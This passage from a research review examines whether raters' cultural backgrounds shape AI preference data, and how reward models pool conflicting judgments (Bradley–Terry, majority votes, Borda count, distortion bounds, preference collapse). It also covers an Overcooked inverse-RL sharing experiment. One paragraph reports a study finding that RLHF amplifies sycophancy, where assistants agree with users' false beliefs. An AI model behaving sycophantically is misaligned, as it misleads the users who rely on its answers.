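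If culture explained 5% of the variation in that weighting, then for a pair of responses in which the two considerations balanced, 59% of raters in one pool would prefer the more considerate response, compared with 41% in the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on the first pool's preferences would score that response about 0.37 points above the other response, and one trained on the second pool's would score it about 0.37 points below.

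Saakyan and colleagues' multilevel models capture differences in strictness, not this kind of weighting, because the zone term adds the same amount to every rating from that zone. The 915 flagged items are somewhat more informative. In 484 of them, the only group to object came from traditional, survival countries, which could simply mean that those raters were stricter. But in another 209, the only group to object came from secular, self-expression countries, and a general difference in strictness can't easily explain both results. Cultures therefore probably disagree about which items are worse, though chance makes it hard to say how often.

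### Offensive comments in 21 countries

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) collected D3, the largest of the eight datasets, so their results are not independent of the analysis above. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, who all said their English was good. Each participant rated 40 items, nearly all social media comments, from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). The researchers chose half of the comments because they were likely to be ambiguous, which probably made disagreement greater than for ordinary text.

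Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the region covering China and nearby countries (both 0.80). Twenty-five of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. The differences remained after controls for age, gender or social status.

Still, individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9%, and region for 0.7%. Country and region together explained 3.6%, about as much as cultural zone explained in the public goods game without punishment (3.9%).

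Participants in China gave unusually low ratings, averaging below 0.6. More than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than in other countries, so the low ratings may reflect who took part. The regional differences remained when participants in China were excluded.

Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Their judgments still differed by region, but somewhat less than those of participants without the definition. Detailed instructions like OpenAI's may therefore reduce cultural differences in judgment without removing them.

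Davani and colleagues also measured participants' moral concerns with a six-scale questionnaire. The care scale, which covers avoiding emotional and physical harm to others, comes closest to regard for others. Two other scales, equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit), concern fairness. The remaining three are loyalty, authority and purity (concern about bodily and spiritual contamination).

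Differences in care and purity partly explained why raters from different regions rated comments differently. The study found no such effect for equality or proportionality. The effects were small, at 0.034 points for care and 0.007 for purity, compared with a gap of 0.39 points between the highest and lowest regions.

The effect of care was clearest between people in the same country. Someone whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. A country's own average care score had no significant effect, although 21 countries are too few to rule one out. The result within countries is some of the best evidence that concern for others affects how people judge texts. It also supports surveying raters themselves instead of choosing them by country.

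### Fairness judgements in the United States

Fairness is closer to regard for others than offensiveness is. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 crowd workers about pairs of comments that differed only in the group they mentioned. For instance, one comment might insult Catholics and the other might insult women. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. They also guessed what the average American would say. The 1,500 pairs were ones on which earlier participants had strongly disagreed.

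People's own views differed by education, age and politics. Compared with those who had a bachelor's degree, people with only a high school education had 0.79 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment. If 30% of graduates accepted it, that would mean about 25% of people who stopped at high school. The odds were also lower for people aged 38 and over than for younger people (0.85), and for political independents than for Democrats (0.81). (The paper's discussion gives the age result the other way round from its own figures.)

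Race, gender and LGBTQ+ identity made no significant difference to people's own views. A developer who balanced a pool by race and gender could therefore still get an unusual set of views on fairness, especially because raters tend to be highly educated.

Guesses about whether the average American would accept unequal treatment differed by race and LGBTQ+ identity as well as by education, age and politics. People aged 38 and over were less likely than younger people to accept it themselves, but more likely to think that the average American would. Raters who try to give the answer their employer expects could therefore differ by age in a way that their own opinions wouldn't predict.

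Lerner and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on different groups' labels to see whether the differences between groups carried over to the classifiers. They trained each one 20 times on different random splits of the data. If a classifier learns its group's view of fairness, it should predict that group's labels better than the other classifiers do, but this often didn't happen. The classifier trained on non-White participants' labels predicted those participants' labels with 55.6% accuracy, while the one trained on White participants' labels predicted the same labels with 58.4% accuracy. Guessing gives 50%. Classifiers trained on labels from Democrats, independents and Republicans performed almost identically.

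Classifiers trained on labels from different genders, races and age groups differed significantly in accuracy on a test set that combined everyone's labels. But the groups supplied different amounts of data, which could make one classifier more accurate than another even if the groups had the same values. The researchers also had too few personal opinions to train on, so they trained the classifiers on raters' guesses about the average American's opinion. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can affect a trained model, but it provides little evidence about whether the model adopts the raters' own idea of fairness.

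### Raters need a real choice

A difference between raters can appear in preference data only if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. For example, if a user wants help replying to an ex-partner and both responses are equally considerate towards the ex, a vengeful rater and a forgiving one can disagree only about style. The value gap (the difference in expressed values between the preferred and rejected responses) will be close to zero whichever of them rates the pair.

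Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that ordinary model responses offer little choice between different values. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. For each prompt, people chose among one standard response from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and three responses that the researchers had written or edited to express different values.

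The researchers also collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, every model leaned towards secular and self-expression values, but only 41% of the people surveyed fell in that range. When a model wrote four separate responses to a prompt, on average 15% of these sets included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Asking a model to write four responses representing "diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

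They then tested whether this lack of variety prevents training from picking up a rater's values. Using prompts from the PRISM dataset, they had GPT-4o stand in for a rater who always chose the response closer to one value, such as tradition. They trained Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO. Fine-tuning on ordinarily sampled responses barely moved the models towards the chosen value, even when the responses came from 21 models. When the responses contrasted, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons.

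This is a serious problem for the whole argument. The simulated rater applied one value to every pair, yet that value had very little effect on the trained model. A modest cultural tendency in human raters would presumably have even less effect with data of this kind.

Models' advice about personal dilemmas also lacks variety. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues wrote 2,262 dilemmas with two possible actions each and compared people's choices with the advice of 25 models. When people were evenly divided, on average more than 91% of a model's repeated answers recommended the same action. Two answers from the same model would therefore recommend different actions at most about one time in six. The researchers had told the models to choose a side, and without that instruction most models often said that either action was possible.

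Models have probably also become more uniform in how considerate they are, because developers train them to avoid harm. If so, comparisons between a current model's own responses may reveal less about raters' regard for others than comparisons from 2022 did.

### What PRISM and Community Alignment can show

PRISM is the best-known dataset that links preferences to detailed information about raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 models. The researchers let participants choose the topics but encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four opening responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

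PRISM can show which models people prefer when they ask about things that matter to them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and one of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among African participants. But even random samples of 100 participants produced quite different rankings, so shifts like these in small regional groups are weak evidence of a cultural difference.

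The larger problem is that people rated responses to their own prompts. Americans asked about abortion more often than other participants did, for example. If a model does badly with Americans, the cause could be their taste or their questions. But Kirk and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, including one about whether God exists from seven religious and seven non-religious participants, and people still disagreed about the responses. These clusters are too small to compare countries, but they show that topics don't explain all of the disagreement.

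Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment partly to fix these problems. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries as their survey. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers generated the responses to contrast with one another, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which could help distinguish an objection to cruelty from an objection to bad writing.

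The survey behind Community Alignment also provides some of the strongest evidence against the second premise. Zhang and colleagues report that the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions explained little of the variation between countries in people's choices, and that choices varied much more within each country. These are the main dimensions separating countries in the World Values Survey, and the responses were designed to differ on them, so a cultural difference had a good chance of appearing.

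Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and about 70% of the prompts tested the two dimensions, so a typical score rests on about seven choices. Even if people had chosen at random, their scores would have varied by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise shouldn't hide differences between countries, though, because each national average covers 3,000 people.

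The prompts may have been too ordinary to bring out cultural differences. For example, a rater's traditional views on religion may not affect how they judge a response about planning a holiday. But most of the prompts developers use to collect ratings are also ordinary, so the result probably holds fairly well for most preference data.

### Ratings that are not stable preferences

A rater's choice may not reflect a settled preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

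They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts differed only in wording, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

If such errors are random, they average out across a large pool, but they also make culture look less important than it is, as noise did in the Global Preferences Survey. In PluriHarms, the errors were partly systematic. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

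Raters from one country could therefore appear more tolerant of harm only because they were less consistent, perhaps because they were tired or found the English difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which makes this less likely. But with 100 raters, the data are a weak test for differences between countries.

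### Response style, language and working conditions

Cultural differences in ratings may also come from response style, a habit of using a scale in a particular way whatever the question, such as choosing or avoiding extreme numbers. Suppose one rater gives two comments 3 and 1 for offensiveness and another gives them 2 and 0. They agree about which comment is worse and by how much, but their averages differ by one point, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest regions in Davani and colleagues' study.

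Response style could therefore partly explain both those regional averages and the fall in rater variance that Saakyan and colleagues found. It could also contribute to the link between care and offensiveness, since people who choose high numbers would score high on both. But that habit should affect all six moral scales, and only care and purity helped to explain the regional differences, so response style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

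Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids most of this problem, because there is no scale for them to use differently. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings would be. For preference data, the best evidence of a cultural difference would be two groups ranking the same responses differently.

Raters may also understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference. Researchers can look for it by matching people from different groups on their overall scores and checking whether they still answer particular items differently.

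The studies by Davani and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues used only English, so an Egyptian participant, for example, was probably judging insults in a second language. Swearing may feel milder in a foreign language, or a reader may miss an insult. Requiring good English also favours people with more exposure to English-language culture, which could make countries look more alike than they are.

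Zhang and colleagues had professional translators translate their survey into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. This let them reach people who don't speak English, but a translated response may be slightly warmer or more formal than the original, so a difference between ratings in France and the United States could come from the wording. Randomly assigning bilingual raters to one language or the other would separate the effect of language from that of culture.

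Differences in working conditions could also be mistaken for cultural differences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress or distressing material can change what raters prefer. Raters who work under the same conditions might change in the same direction, so averaging their ratings wouldn't remove the effect. If a company's Kenyan raters spent their mornings reading violent material and its American raters did not, a difference in their afternoon ratings could look like a cultural one. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data.

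### Regard for others, or only harm and offence

Few of these studies measure regard for others. People can object to a comment because it hurts someone, is obscene or insults their religion, and an offensiveness rating does not distinguish between these reasons.

| Study | What people judged | Regard for others? | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saakyan and colleagues | Harm, offence and stereotypes | No | Many, unevenly covered |
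| Davani and colleagues | Offensiveness | Only through the care questionnaire | 21 |
| Lerner and colleagues | Equal treatment of comments about different groups | Fairness, but not welfare | United States |
| Zhang and colleagues (survey) | Responses with contrasting values | Not in the main analysis | 5 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Quality of chatbot responses | No | 38 |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Harm and response quality | No | Not compared |
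| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Which of two actions is better | Yes, as part of empathy | Mainly the United States and United Kingdom |

Taubenfeld and colleagues came closest to answering this question. One of their four traits was empathy, which included putting other people's needs first and protecting the less fortunate. For each dilemma, ten raters from a pool of 550 chose the action they thought better. English, American and other raters each favoured the empathetic action 42% of the time. Support varied slightly more by age, from 47% among raters under 35 to 41–42% among older groups.

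This is evidence against a cultural difference, but it isn't strong. England and the United States are culturally close, and the "other" raters supplied only 554 of about 7,700 judgements on empathy. Even if those judgements were independent, the true figure for that group could easily be four points higher or lower. The group also combines people from different countries, whose differences could cancel out.

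The averages could also hide disagreements. The researchers wrote the dilemmas so that the empathetic action would be the better choice in some, the worse choice in others and a close call in the rest. Two countries could have the same average even if one favoured helping friends and the other helping strangers. Comparing countries on each type of dilemma would be a better test for differences than comparing their overall support for empathy.

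Researchers could also measure raters' views of fairness directly. In *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020) proposed having 1,000 American crowd workers transcribe handwriting and then vote on how to divide bonus pay, with a later version in India. Half the workers would vote on real bonuses and half on hypothetical ones. The paper reports no results. If the same workers also chose between chatbot responses, researchers could see whether people who share money differently also judge texts differently.

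Community Alignment may already contain enough data for a simpler test. Researchers could select pairs in which one response is clearly more considerate of a third party, and compare how often raters in each country chose it. To reliably detect a difference between rates of 50% and 55%, they would need about 1,600 independent choices from each of two countries. The dataset has far more comparisons than that, but it is unclear how many involve a third party.

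## How a mixed pool of raters becomes one reward function

A developer who hires raters in two countries usually fits one reward model to everyone's choices, with no information about who made which choice. If the two groups judge some pairs of responses differently, the model has to combine their conflicting judgments into a single score for each response. This works much like an election, so much of the recent research on it comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

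### One score from two groups

Take one prompt and two responses, one of which is more generous to a third party. Raters in group A choose the generous response 80% of the time, and raters in group B choose it 40% of the time. If A supplies a share w of the judgements, the pool as a whole chooses the generous response at the rate

p = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w)

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability of a preference equals the rate of that preference in the data. If raters choose the generous response in a share p of comparisons and the scores can take any value, its score is therefore ln(p / (1 − p)) higher than the other response's.

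| Group A's share of judgements | Pooled rate | Lead of the generous response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.44 | −0.24 |

The two responses get equal scores when group A supplies 25% of the judgements, because the pooled raters then choose each response exactly half the time. Below 25%, the reward model gives the higher score to the less generous response.

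Group A needs to make only slightly more than a quarter of the judgements for its preference to prevail, because its members choose more consistently. They split 80–20, while group B splits 60–40 in the other direction. The consistency could come from stronger feelings, or from clearer instructions, better English or shorter shifts. Tired or confused raters choose closer to 50–50, so their group loses influence even if its members care just as much.

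The reward model learns only from the raters' average preference. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the average of its raters' individual chances of choosing a response. A pool where everyone chooses the generous response 60% of the time would therefore produce the same scores as one where 60% of people always choose it and the rest never do.

The learned lead of 0.41 is lower than the average of the leads the two groups would produce separately. Group A's judgements alone would give 1.39 and group B's −0.41, which average 0.49 with equal shares. The difference is small here, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of such groups. Some lead always fits the pooled rate for two responses, but with three or more there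 may be no set of scores that fits all the pooled rates, so the reward model can only approximate them.

### Majority votes

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If three raters come from the pool at random, the chance that at least two of them choose the generous response is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With three raters per pair, majority voting raises a pooled rate of 0.60 to 0.648 and the lead from 0.41 to 0.61. The leads for the other two pools in the table become 1.77 and −0.36, so the gap between them grows from 1.39 to 2.13. With 11 raters per pair, a rate of 0.60 would become about 0.75. Majority voting therefore makes the reward model both more confident and more sensitive to the pool's composition.

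The rate also depends on how the developer assigns pairs to raters. If every pair went to three raters from the same group, with each group rating half of the pairs, the rate would rise only to 0.624.

Majority voting gives a 2–1 split the same label as a unanimous decision. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, proposes as a hypothesis to test that reward models may become overconfident for similar reasons on items that raters disagree on.

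### Votes and average welfare

A reward model can also give a higher score to a response that makes its raters worse off on average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response X to response Y by 2 points of utility, and 40% prefer Y by 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses X 88% of the time and the second chooses it 0.7% of the time. X therefore wins about 53% of comparisons and gets the higher score, but Y's average utility is 0.8 points higher (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2).

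The curve that turns utility into choices flattens at the extremes. Someone with a gap of 5 already chooses Y almost every time, so a gap of 10 would barely change the data. In this example, X gets the higher score when its supporters make up more than 56% of the pool, although average utility favours Y until they exceed 71%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. An imaginary company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

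Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Other information might help. For example, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how long people take to choose.

"Average welfare" here assumes that a gap of 5 means as much for one person as for another, which choices alone can't establish. Raters from a culture where people answer more decisively would appear to have stronger preferences. The term also refers to the raters' own satisfaction with the responses, so if most raters don't care about a third party, a reward model could maximise their average utility while ignoring that person.

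### Borda count

With only two responses, the one that wins more than half of the comparisons gets the higher score. For larger sets, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other responses.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model that can give every response any score. (The proof also uses a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution.)

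Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that when two responses face the same set of opponents, the best fit gives a higher score to the one that won more often. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score can reduce the loss, so the response's average predicted chance of winning must equal the rate at which it actually won. Against the same opponents, a higher predicted chance of winning requires a higher score.

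*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how combining preferences can go wrong with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats red and green by 3–2 each, and red beats green 5–0, so adding up the votes gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. A reward model would score red highest, although most people prefer blue. If green weren't an option, it would score blue highest.

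Blue would also win if the developer took a majority vote on each pair before training, because it wins both of its contests. Halpern and colleagues explain that this step replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Whether a developer keeps every judgement or only the majority's can therefore change which response comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If two of blue's supporters pretended to like red least, red would drop to 5 wins and blue would come first. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who rate responses in a chat product might do it to change the product's behaviour.

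Another weakness is that the ranking depends on which responses people compare. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups who disagree about two responses. When a third response rises from 2% to 4% of the responses sampled for comparison, the first two swap places in the ranking. This happens even with unlimited data, and DPO has the same problem. Language models usually write the responses that raters compare, and they often repeat an answer in different words. Each version counts as a separate response in the comparisons, so this repetition helps determine which group's preferred response ranks higher.

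Borda count also tends to favour compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Similarly, a pool that mixes people who favour friends with people who favour strangers could produce a reward model that scores vague advice highest, although each group would prefer a clear answer.

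Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average utility produce the same ranking if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each one. Ordinary carelessness may meet these conditions, but cultural differences probably don't, because they should affect ratings of responses about family or revenge more than ratings of responses about spreadsheets.

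### How much welfare a single score can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss of average utility can be. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model delivers. With a distortion of 2, users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

Their model puts each user's utility for a response between 0 and 1. A number s (β in the paper) describes how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

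D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most D².

| s | How often a rater chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any method (D) | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

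More reliable raters allow a larger loss because raters who always pick their favourite reveal only the order of their preferences. If people instead waver when their preferences are weak and choose firmly when they are strong, how often they choose a response also gives some information about how much they care.

To prove that some loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who get a utility of 1 from one response and nothing from any other. The majority gets nothing from that response and a little utility from each of the others. With the right group sizes, the raters split 50–50 on every pair of responses, so no one can tell from the data which response matters so much to the minority.

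The penalty can make the worst case much worse. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of the other responses then depend mostly on how they do against it, and the reward model may rank them wrongly against each other. The penalty keeps the assistant from switching to the rare response, so the assistant has to choose among the others, whose scores are unreliable. In this case, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. The distortion has no upper limit if developers' choices of the two responses in each pair are correlated.

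Typical losses may be far smaller than these limits. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They trained one policy for everyone with Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF that achieves the best possible guarantee (D). A policy chosen for the worst-served group would have given it about 1.28 times as much utility as the shared policy did. But we can't infer much about disagreements over revenge or family duty from tastes in coffee, and the figure is for Nash learning, not RLHF.

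### From a small lead to a near-certain answer

Training the assistant against the reward model can turn a narrow preference into something close to a rule. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the starting odds of one response over another by

e^(k × lead)

Here k is the strength of optimisation, which increases as the developer weakens the penalty. The table shows how often an assistant would give the generous response in the two-group example if it started at 50%.

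| Group A's share of judgements | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 44% | 23% | 8% |

At k = 1, the assistant reproduces the pool's split. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) relate this kind of outcome to a "random dictatorship", in which a randomly chosen person decides each case. A minority would get its way some of the time at k = 1, but almost never at k = 10.

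Strong optimisation also makes the effect of pool composition very uneven. At k = 10, raising group A's share from 10% to 50% takes the assistant from 8% to 98%, while raising it from 50% to 90% changes almost nothing. For a given prompt, a change in the pool therefore matters mainly if it moves group A's share across the tipping point, which is 25% in this example.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the extreme case in which 51% of raters prefer one response, the developer uses no penalty, and the ideal policy gives that response every time. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". With a penalty, such a narrow majority has much less effect. A 51–49 split gives a lead of only 0.04, so k would have to be about 115 to raise the share of the time the assistant gives the majority's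 response from 50% to 99%.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training by having the assistant write several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N, and it uses only the order of the scores. If half of the assistant's responses are generous and all of those score even slightly higher than the rest, the best of five will be generous 97% of the time. In practice, clarity and accuracy also affect the scores, so the chosen response would be generous less often.

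*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studied the same mechanism in a different trait, the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. They found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that optimisation changed the assistant's behaviour in every setup they tested. They also showed that the size of the change depends on how often the starting model writes each kind of response. For example, if it wrote the generous response 1% of the time, a lead of 0.41 at k = 5 would raise this to only 7%.

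### Contested and agreed pairs

As with the safety ratings in the previous section, a difference between groups matters mostly on contested items, and strong optimisation sharpens the contrast. If group A is five percentage points more likely than group B to choose the generous response, a pool with 90% of its judgements from A and the rest from B will choose it four points more often than a pool with 10% from A.

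| | Group A | Group B | Pooled rate, 90% from A | Pooled rate, 10% from A | Assistant at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed pair | 95% | 90% | 94.5% | 90.5% | Over 99.9% with either pool |
| Contested pair | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52% | 48% | 69% or 31% |

On the agreed pair, the lead falls from 2.84 to 2.25, but the assistant behaves the same way. With only two responses, changing the groups' shares can reverse the order only if the majorities in groups A and B prefer different responses.

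Cultural differences in judging texts seem fairly small, so pairs on which the groups' majorities disagree are probably a minority. An average over all prompts could easily hide the effect of pool composition on these pairs, so a fair test would analyze them separately.

### How real preference data differ

So far, both groups have judged the same prompts, but raters often write their own, as Anthropic's crowd workers and the participants in PRISM did. Suppose each group supplies half of the judgements overall, but group A supplies 90% of those about family and 10% of those about money. If the choice rates are the same as before, the reward model will learn a lead of 1.15 for generous responses about family and −0.24 for those about money. The pool would look balanced in the developer's records, even though one group supplied most of the judgements on each topic.

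*MiCRo* (2025) allows for this by letting each group's weight depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem as confounding, meaning that a rater's background affects both the questions they ask and the answers they prefer. For instance, doctors might ask more technical medical questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour jargon for any question that looks technical, even one from a worried patient.

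Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also note that often no more than one person judges each pair. The training data then contain a single choice for each pair rather than a pooled rate of 0.60, so the reward model has to estimate the rate from other pairs that seem similar. This helps it detect a slight tendency across thousands of judgements, but it may attribute the tendency to the wrong feature. For example, if the generous responses in the data are usually longer, the model may learn to reward length.

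Even asking many people about one pair gives an imprecise estimate. With 40 independent judgements and a true rate of 0.60, the observed rate would typically be off by about eight percentage points. That is twice the difference in true rate between a pool with 50% of its judgements from group A and one with 40%.

Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because they use the same parameters for all of them. Their rankings can therefore differ from the Borda ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that a linear reward model, which adds up weighted features of a response, can score B above A even when every rater prefers A. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to some more flexible models, including small neural networks, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

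The failure happens because some kinds of comparison influence the fit more than others. If most pairs differ in clarity and only a few differ in kindness, the parameters that best fit all the data may rank the kindness pairs wrongly. The proofs use constructed examples, so they don't show how often this happens in large reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy also consider unanimity more relevant to a short list of written principles than to a large group of raters, who rarely all agree.

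Under certain conditions, a linear reward model provably ranks one response above another whenever every rater does. One condition is that the comparisons cover all kinds of difference between responses evenly, and ordinary preference data are probably far from even. Very few of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgement, so its scores for such prompts may depend heavily on what it learned from the others.

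## Experiments that train on one group's behaviour or ratings

If two groups of raters disagree, a model trained on one group's data should behave differently from a model trained on the other's. Few researchers have tested this. Lerner and colleagues tested it for judgements of fairness, with unclear results. Other teams have since used toxicity ratings, survey answers and a video game, and only the video game study measured altruism directly.

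### Sharing onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player controlled a chef in one half of a kitchen and earned 10 points for every onion soup they delivered in a 60-second round. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove, while the chef in the other half had to walk much further. The player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this took time away from cooking. Players didn't know that the other chef was a computer program. It called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

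In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. The difference was highly significant and about 0.4 standard deviations in size, so a player's group explains roughly 4% of the variation in sharing. Cultural zone explained almost the same proportion of the variation in contributions in the public goods game without punishment.

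Some of this gap probably comes from gender. Men shared more than women, and the researchers estimated that gender had twice the effect of cultural group. Men made up 48% of the Latino players but only 22% of the White players. If that estimate is right, the difference in gender mix would account for a third to a half of the raw gap. Oliveira and colleagues report that Latino players still shared significantly more after controlling for gender, age and politics. But they describe no such correction to the data used to train their AI agents, so the higher proportion of men in the Latino group probably influenced what the "Latino" agent learned.

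In the second round, players moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and a random half of them had a partner who shared onions. Those players shared considerably more when they returned to the easy side in the third round, while the rest hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White players was significant only in the first round. A minute with a generous partner changed how people played, which suggests that the first-round gap does not reflect a fixed trait of either group.

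### From play to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues trained the agents with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the rewards and the program finds behaviour that earns them. Fitting a reward model works in much the same way as inverse reinforcement learning, with raters' choices between texts as the observed behaviour.

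The researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the shared counter. Players gave the onion away in 476 of the sequences (16%). Fast players handled more onions and so supplied more sequences, just as a prolific rater supplies more preference data.

The researchers described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, including the chef's position, whether there was an onion on the shared counter, and whether the other chef had one. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward. Training repeated four steps:

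1. Train an agent to earn as much as possible under the current reward function.
2. Estimate how often the agent ends up in each situation.
3. Compare this with how often the human players were in the same situation.
4. Raise the reward for situations that people reached more often than the agent did, and lower it for those they reached less often.

The team fitted one reward function to the Latino players' sequences and another to the White players'. For comparison, they fitted two more to extreme cases, one using only sequences in which players shared and one using only sequences in which they didn't.

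Each function's sharing ratio is its average reward along sharing sequences divided by its average reward along cooking sequences, so a higher ratio means more reward for giving an onion away relative to cooking. The ratio was higher for the function trained on Latino players than for the one trained on White players, and both fell between the two extremes.

The inputs have plain meanings, so the researchers could also see what each function rewarded. Both gave a high value to onions in the player's own pot. If that value is set to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino function and 0.08 in the White one. These weights differ by a factor of more than three, but the players' sharing differed by a factor of only 1.7, so a learned weight is not a direct measure of a group's generosity. The researchers report only one set of weights for each group, so it is hard to tell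 how much the weights would change with a different sample of players.

### New kitchens and a donation task

Oliveira and colleagues next designed six new layouts to test whether the reward functions would work outside the original kitchen. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, about as many in one, and more in two. Without further training, the function learned from the Latino group gave a higher sharing ratio than the one learned from the White group in all six.

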